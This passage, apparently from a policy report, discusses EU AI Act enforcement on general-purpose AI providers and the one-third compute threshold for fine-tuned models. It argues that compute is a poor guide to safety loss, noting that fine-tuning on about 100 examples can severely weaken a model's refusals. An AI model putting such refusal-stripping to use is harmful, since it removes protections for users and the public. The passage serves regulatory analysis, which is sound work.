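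The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the one-third threshold and says that most fine-tuning will fall below it. It also says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

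The amount of computation used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to whether the model has become less safe. Training a 70-billion-parameter model once on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly 1/800,000 of the lower threshold, yet a dataset of that size can severely weaken a model's refusals. The Commission could still decide that such a change significantly affects systemic risk, because the one-third test is only indicative. But a company that relied on the threshold alone would conclude that it had no duties as a model provider.
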